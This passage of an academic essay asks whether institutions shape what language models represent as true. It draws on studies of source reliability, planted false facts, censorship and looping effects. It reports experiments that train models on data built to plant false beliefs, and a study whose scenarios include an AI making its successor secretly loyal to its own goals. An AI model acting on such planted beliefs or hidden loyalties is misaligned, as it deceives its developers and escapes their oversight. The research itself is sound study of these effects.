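Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's record affects how much a model later learns from it, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for a source whose statements always fitted the answers and a source whose statements never did.

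The researchers then trained the model on new aliases, using both strings but giving no questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if the statement had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it increased with model size. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, a string the model had never seen worked better than the reliable one, which remains unexplained.

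Training can also make a model treat statements in a particular part of its prompt as true. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents that assumed thousands of false facts, and put each fact between two markers before its document. When they then put a new false fact between the markers, the model treated it as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% before the training. Using the Jacobian lens, they found no sign that the model registered the fact as false. However, it abandoned the fact more easily when contradicted than a model trained on the fact itself. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the result may not extend to every kind of statement.

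An experiment by Slocum and colleagues counts against the hypothesis about reliable sources. They rewrote their documents to attribute the false facts to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. The attribution did not affect how strongly the model believed the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, which suggests that style may matter more than a famous name. But none of the versions used a source with a bad reputation, and no source contradicted another, so the experiment did not test how a model handles conflicting sources, such as a ministry and a human rights group that disagree.

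### Suppressed facts and missing facts

An institution's effect on what a model represents depends heavily on whether the training text contains the facts. The web has many accounts of the Tiananmen protests, so a Chinese developer that trains on a large part of it will include many of them. Post-training can then make the model avoid the subject, but removing the knowledge itself would be much harder. A government has more influence over what a model represents about an event that only its own newspapers reported. If the training text contains no other account, no prompt can elicit one. Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis implies that even a model with a good general representation of truth could not apply it where the text contains no true statements.

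The planted facts fit this distinction. The false events that no training text contradicted passed every test for genuine knowledge, while the false law of gravity, which contradicted a great deal of other text, remained fragile. A state that wants to hide a famine would therefore have to do more than keep the word "famine" out of the newspapers, because census figures, grain prices and emigrants' letters would all give a model some basis for inferring that many people had died. The state could hide a minister's private remark just by withholding it, since the remark leaves no such traces.

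A censored model can still represent facts that it has been trained not to state. If a new model learned about the subject only from the censored model's answers, it would learn the official account without those facts.

Missing facts are also much harder to detect than suppressed ones. A model that suppresses a fact may occasionally state it, or may classify its own answer as false. If the model never learned the fact, it would give the official account every time and classify it as accurate, and a probe would find nothing unusual. To discover the gap, a researcher would have to compare the model with an outside source, such as an archive or a model trained on different text.

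## Where influence stops short of determination

A government that controls every record of an event can determine what a model represents about that event. The claim that social structure determines a model's concepts is much stronger, because it covers every category into which the model sorts things. Determinists, who hold this view, usually argue for it by finding signs of institutional influence in one category after another.

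### What determination would require

A navy that commissions a chart of an estuary decides the scale, asks for depths and leaves out the footpaths, so its choices affect the whole chart. But if the channel had run a mile further east, the chart would show it there. Evidence of the navy's choices shows that the navy was a cause of the chart, but not that it was the only one.

Institutions determine a model's concepts only if the concepts would have been different had the institutions differed and the world stayed the same, and would not have changed had only the world differed. *What is social construction?* (2001), an essay in the TLS, places something like the first condition at the core of the idea of social construction: a society with other needs, values or interests might well have built the thing differently. Waight and colleagues' training on scripted news and comparisons between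 groups of annotators both provide evidence about this first condition. Neither can establish determination, because neither varies the world.

One could vary both the world and the society describing it, using small models and invented worlds. In one world the red mushrooms are poisonous, and in the other the white ones are. One society sorts its mushrooms by the clan that owns the wood, and another by the month of picking. Pairing each world with each society gives four collections of text, all of which mention who fell ill after eating what. A researcher would train a model on each collection and measure how much the models' groupings of mushrooms differ. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting parameters will also differ a little, and this difference, D₀, is the baseline. The three views predict different results.

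| Comparison | Determination | Convergence | Influence by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different society, same world | More than D₀ | About D₀ | More than D₀ |
| Same society, different world | About D₀ | More than D₀ | More than D₀ |

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, but training models from scratch with only one thing changed is feasible on a moderate scale. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. Each run took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip.

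A language model learns about mushrooms only from what people wrote, so a change in the world reaches it only as a change in text. A determinist may object that text is social, which is true, but information can pass through an institution without originating there. For example, a newspaper prints the times of high water, which depend mainly on the moon. The editor can drop the tide table, but if the editor changed the times, people whose boats ran aground would soon complain.

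Some philosophers deny that there is an unconstructed world to vary. Remhof describes a view, associated with William James and Nelson Goodman, that society constructs all objects, including quarks and stars. He explains that people who hold this view do not think objects are merely collections of ideas. They therefore seem to allow for some material to which people apply their categories, and an experimenter could vary that material instead.

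### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

A belief that a model owes entirely to an institution may still be true. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of its origin the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, credits the name to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. The post's example is an argument against smoking bans on the grounds that Nazi Germany had one. The evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and people would have found it even if the Nazis had never existed. Likewise, a model that learned from a health ministry's leaflets that smoking is harmful is still right.

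Sometimes a belief's origin does matter. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) calls a process "off track" if it does not track the truth, such as deciding what to believe by tossing a coin. He argues that people who learn that such a process explains their belief are no longer justified in holding it. A doting mother who would admire whatever her son did is in this position.

Probability theory expresses the same point. The effect of a report on the odds that a claim is true is

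odds after = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

Suppose good and bad harvests are equally common. A grain exchange announces a good harvest after 90% of good ones and 10% of bad ones, so its announcement multiplies the odds of a good harvest by 9 and raises the probability from 50% to 90%. A state newspaper announces a good harvest after every good one and 95% of bad ones, so its announcement multiplies the odds by about 1.05 and raises the probability only to 51%. If 200 newspapers print the same script, the probability is still 51%, because they would all print it after 95% of bad harvests too. A reader who mistook them for 200 independent reports would put the odds at about 28,500 to 1. Pretraining does little to discourage this mistake in a model, since every copy counts as more text to predict unless the developer removes duplicates.

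Kahane argues that an off-track cause, one that does not track the truth, undermines a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for processes that do track the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that partial influence on his beliefs is no objection to the theory of relativity. Suppose a developer trains a model to call a vaccine safe because the company fears lawsuits. If the model had already learned the results of clinical trials and gave the same answer before this training, the fear of lawsuits does not explain the answer in Kahane's sense. Even a successful argument of this kind shows only that a belief is unjustified, and the belief may still be true.

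The determinist's best reply is that the evidence itself comes from institutions, which choose what to check. They run the clinical trials, compile the harvest statistics and test the models' answers. A state may count tractors but never count hungry people, and a company may measure whether customers return but not whether its chatbot's advice was right. The determinist is right that institutions choose the questions, and facts that nobody collects are missing from training data just as censored facts are.

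Choosing a question doesn't fix its answer. A tobacco company can decide whether to pay for a study of lung disease, but the result depends on the patients' lungs. The case for determinism is much stronger if the company can also bury results it dislikes. The published studies would then be favourable whatever the research found, so they would provide about as much evidence as the state newspaper's harvest reports. The choice of checks therefore comes close to determining what a model represents as true when one institution both picks the question and controls who hears the answer. But if any social origin discredits a belief, then determinism is discredited too, because it also has a social origin. Kahane notes that such arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute.

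### When following an institution is following the truth

Institutions make some statements true. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, calls these institutional facts. For example, a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only if people accept such paper as money. He contrasts these with brute facts, which need no institution, such as the fact that Mount Everest has snow near its summit. Tieffenbach lists kings, universities and frontiers among the other things that would not exist if people did not believe in them. Philosophers dispute how belief creates such things, and Larue compares Searle's account of money with several rivals, but the argument here doesn't depend on which account is right.

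Searle stresses that institutional facts can be objective. Whether the bill in your pocket is worth five dollars doesn't depend on your opinion. A model that learned from the US Treasury what counts as a dollar is following an institution and getting the answer right. The same holds for who is prime minister of Norway, or which side of a settled border a village is on. Herrmann and Levinstein's worry that a probe may track accepted belief instead of truth matters much less here, because general acceptance is a large part of what makes such statements true.

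An institution's authority has limits even in matters it is responsible for deciding. An electoral commission can make a candidate president by declaring her elected, but it can't make the ballots match the total it announced. A model that repeats both the declaration and the total is right about who holds the office but may be wrong about the votes. People can also mistake a fact created by an institution for one that exists independently of it. Officials in apartheid South Africa assigned each person to a race, and a model trained on their files could state correctly which race the law gave someone. But the model would be wrong if it also learned from the files that these categories were natural divisions of humanity.

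Institutions do fix the correct answers to many questions about jobs, laws, prices and ranks, and these subjects make up much of what people ask chatbots about. A determinist can count this as a large concession. But institutions fix these answers because the subjects are themselves institutional, so it doesn't follow that they also determine a model's concepts of stones and rivers, as the strong claim requires.

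### The idea and the thing

*The Social Construction of What?* (Hacking, 1999) recommends asking exactly what someone is calling a construction. One of Hacking's examples is a book on the social construction of women refugees. The book is about the idea of "the woman refugee", which legislators, lawyers, social workers and activists developed and which had come to seem inevitable. It would be pointless to announce that social events drive women from their homes, because everybody knows that. Likewise, nobody writes about the social construction of the Federal Reserve, because nobody doubts that people set it up. But Hacking can imagine a startling book on the idea of "the economy", which rarely appeared on front pages forty years earlier.

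The distinction applies to the chatbot that drew trees without roots. Society can have constructed only the model's idea of a tree, because trees have roots whether or not a chatbot draws them. In *The Reality of Social Construction*, Elder-Vass argues that social scientists should be both realists and constructionists. A person can consistently be a realist about trees and a constructionist about a particular idea of them.

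In Hacking's analysis, the basic constructionist thesis about a category is that it need not exist, or need not be as it is, because the nature of things does not determine it. Determinists also need to show that society determines it. If nature does not determine a category, society may, but so may a quirk of the learning procedure or the random numbers with which training begins. Showing that a model could have had a different concept of a tree therefore does not show that society determined the concept it has.

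### People who change when others classify them

An idea is harder to separate from the thing it describes when that thing is a person who hears about the idea. Hacking calls this a looping effect, in which experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts revise the classification. The lecture *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) describes how this happened with multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people developed the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists routinely drew out more personalities, and television talk shows spread the idea that child abuse was the cause. *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* explains that a quark, by contrast, does not interact with the word "quark".

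Looping does not make the underlying condition imaginary. Hacking thinks it absurd to say that autism did not exist before Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis in 1943. He thinks high-functioning autism did not exist in 1950 as a way for people to understand themselves and deal with their families, employers and friends. If researchers found a rare set of genetic anomalies behind most cases of autism, those anomalies would stay the same while the lives of people with the diagnosis continued to change. Hacking also dropped his earlier view that kinds which interact with their labels form a distinct class. Tsou (2025) likewise thinks looping is a poor way to separate the human sciences from the natural sciences, and argues that biological kinds support stable inferences.

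A model trained on text from before 1950 and one trained on text from 2000 would likely have different concepts of autism, and both could be largely right about the people of their time. Clinics and schools influenced both the people and the text, but they did not control the outcome. Hacking counts resistance among the forces that change a classification, and mentions high-functioning autistic people who talk of forming a liberation front and want others to stop trying to make them like everyone else.

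### What AI systems learn about themselves

AI systems may be an even purer case of looping, because developers train them on what people write about AI. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, argues that the models behind the first chat assistants had to predict how an AI assistant would behave when assistants were still new. The models drew on human behavior, fiction about AI and, over time, the output of earlier models, which led some later assistants to claim wrongly that they were ChatGPT. An assistant's "I" also has no settled meaning and could refer to the parameters, the character the model plays or a whole family of models. The paper reports that telling a model to adopt one of these identities can change its actions as much as giving it a different goal.

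*Making Up a Mimic* (Fellows, 2023) argues that present AI tools belong to indifferent kinds, which, like quarks, do not respond to how they are classified, and that their designers have made them look interactive. *Social Construction in the Age of AI* (Beyer, 2025), by contrast, applies looping to AI companions, partners and therapists, and rejects accounts that give non-human things only an indirect part in classification. The disagreement may depend partly on whether a thing must understand its label to respond to it. A loop through training text requires no understanding, so it could exist even if Fellows is right.

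Tice and colleagues tested one part of such a loop by asking whether text about badly behaved AI makes a model misaligned, meaning inclined to act against what its developers intend. They used 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents. AI systems chose the misaligned action in one model's invented documents and the aligned action in the other's. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

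| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The first column is partly a test of memory, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations like the one in each question. They generated none for the textbook questions, where aligned examples still had a large effect but misaligned examples had no effect.

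All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model given aligned examples chose it 9% of the time. The model given misaligned examples now chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text, although Tice and colleagues say that other ways of adding such text did cause a lasting increase. What people write about AI influences how a model predicts an AI will act, but later training can reverse the effect. A model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of what it would do with real tools, or of what it represents as true about itself.

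An AI assistant can be wrong about itself, whatever people expect of it. Engineers can check, for example, whether it has access to last week's conversation or which company trained it. *The Artificial Self* reports that models occasionally mention physical actions they have taken, which is false for a chatbot with no body. The determinist's view that an AI system has no nature of its own to misdescribe seems fair for some questions, such as what "I" refers to, which has several consistent answers.

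### Institutions that contradict one another

Social structure can determine a concept only if the institutions in it agree, and often they don't. Most psychiatrists, for example, rejected the diagnosis of multiple personality. Hacking describes a doctor in Ontario whose patient announced that she had it. The doctor asked to see her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph, and said that this was the only person he was treating. A model trained on case notes from both doctors who accepted the diagnosis and doctors who rejected it does not learn a single official view of such a patient.

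Training to predict text rewards a model for distinguishing between sources that disagree. Suppose that half the articles about a strike come from a ministry that calls it illegal and half from a union that calls it lawful. A model that ignores the source can at best give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit each time. A model that identifies the source can reduce that loss to almost zero. Consistent with this, the tiny model of Joshi and colleagues could recover both a reliable and an unreliable writer's answer. However, this reasoning covers only what training rewards, not how well large models keep track of which source holds which view.

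Institutions that contradict each other may still share their deepest assumptions. A ministry and a union can both take wage labour for granted, and opposing camps of psychiatrists both assume that there are such things as patients and diagnoses. This limits how far their disagreements can free a model from their influence, because a model gets an alternative only where somebody has put the disagreement in writing. But some shared assumptions are shared because they are true, such as the psychiatrists' assumption that patients need oxygen. Agreement among institutions therefore does not reveal which assumptions are merely social. Only an experiment that varies the world as well as the society could separate those from the assumptions that hold because of how the world is.

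A chatbot usually gives one answer by default, and whose answer that is depends on the developer's raters and instructions. The developer therefore has a great deal of influence over what most users read. But a user can still get the union's view by asking for it, which would be impossible if the ministry had determined the model's concepts.

### How much room each kind of concept leaves

An institution has the most influence over a concept when its decision makes a statement true, or when nobody can catch a mistake. Biological concepts often combine a boundary that an institution chose with facts it doesn't control. In 1998 the World Health Organization defined obesity as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) above 30. Someone 1.70 metres tall is therefore obese at 87 kilograms but not at 86. A committee could move that boundary and a model would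 learn the new one, but nobody's weight or risk of diabetes would change.

The limits of institutional influence are hardest to identify for evaluative concepts, such as cruelty and fairness. Kahane points out that people often run out of reasons in evaluative matters and rely on intuition, so a belief may have no other support once someone has explained the intuition away. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* replies that there may be moral truths, which people sometimes recognise. If so, a purely causal account of moral beliefs is as incomplete as a purely causal account of mathematical ones. Institutions seem to have a great deal of influence over these concepts on either view, but one can be sure that nothing else limits it only if there are no moral truths.

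The table applies these considerations to four kinds of concept. Its entries are based on argument rather than measurement, and many concepts belong in more than one row.

| Kind of concept | Examples | What an institution can change | What limits it | Room for institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Distance, mass, tides | Names, units and what gets measured | A mistake spoils predictions about many other things | Little |
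| Biological | Autism, obesity, poisonous mushrooms | Boundaries, and how people live with a diagnosis | Bodies keep their causes and risks wherever the boundary lies | Some |
| Social | Money, borders, offices | Often the fact itself | Other people must accept it, and ballots or prices may contradict official claims | A great deal, though following the institution is often correct |
| Evaluative | Cruelty, fairness, toxicity | Which cases count, and how severely a model judges them | Argument, rival institutions and moral truths, if there are any | Probably the most |
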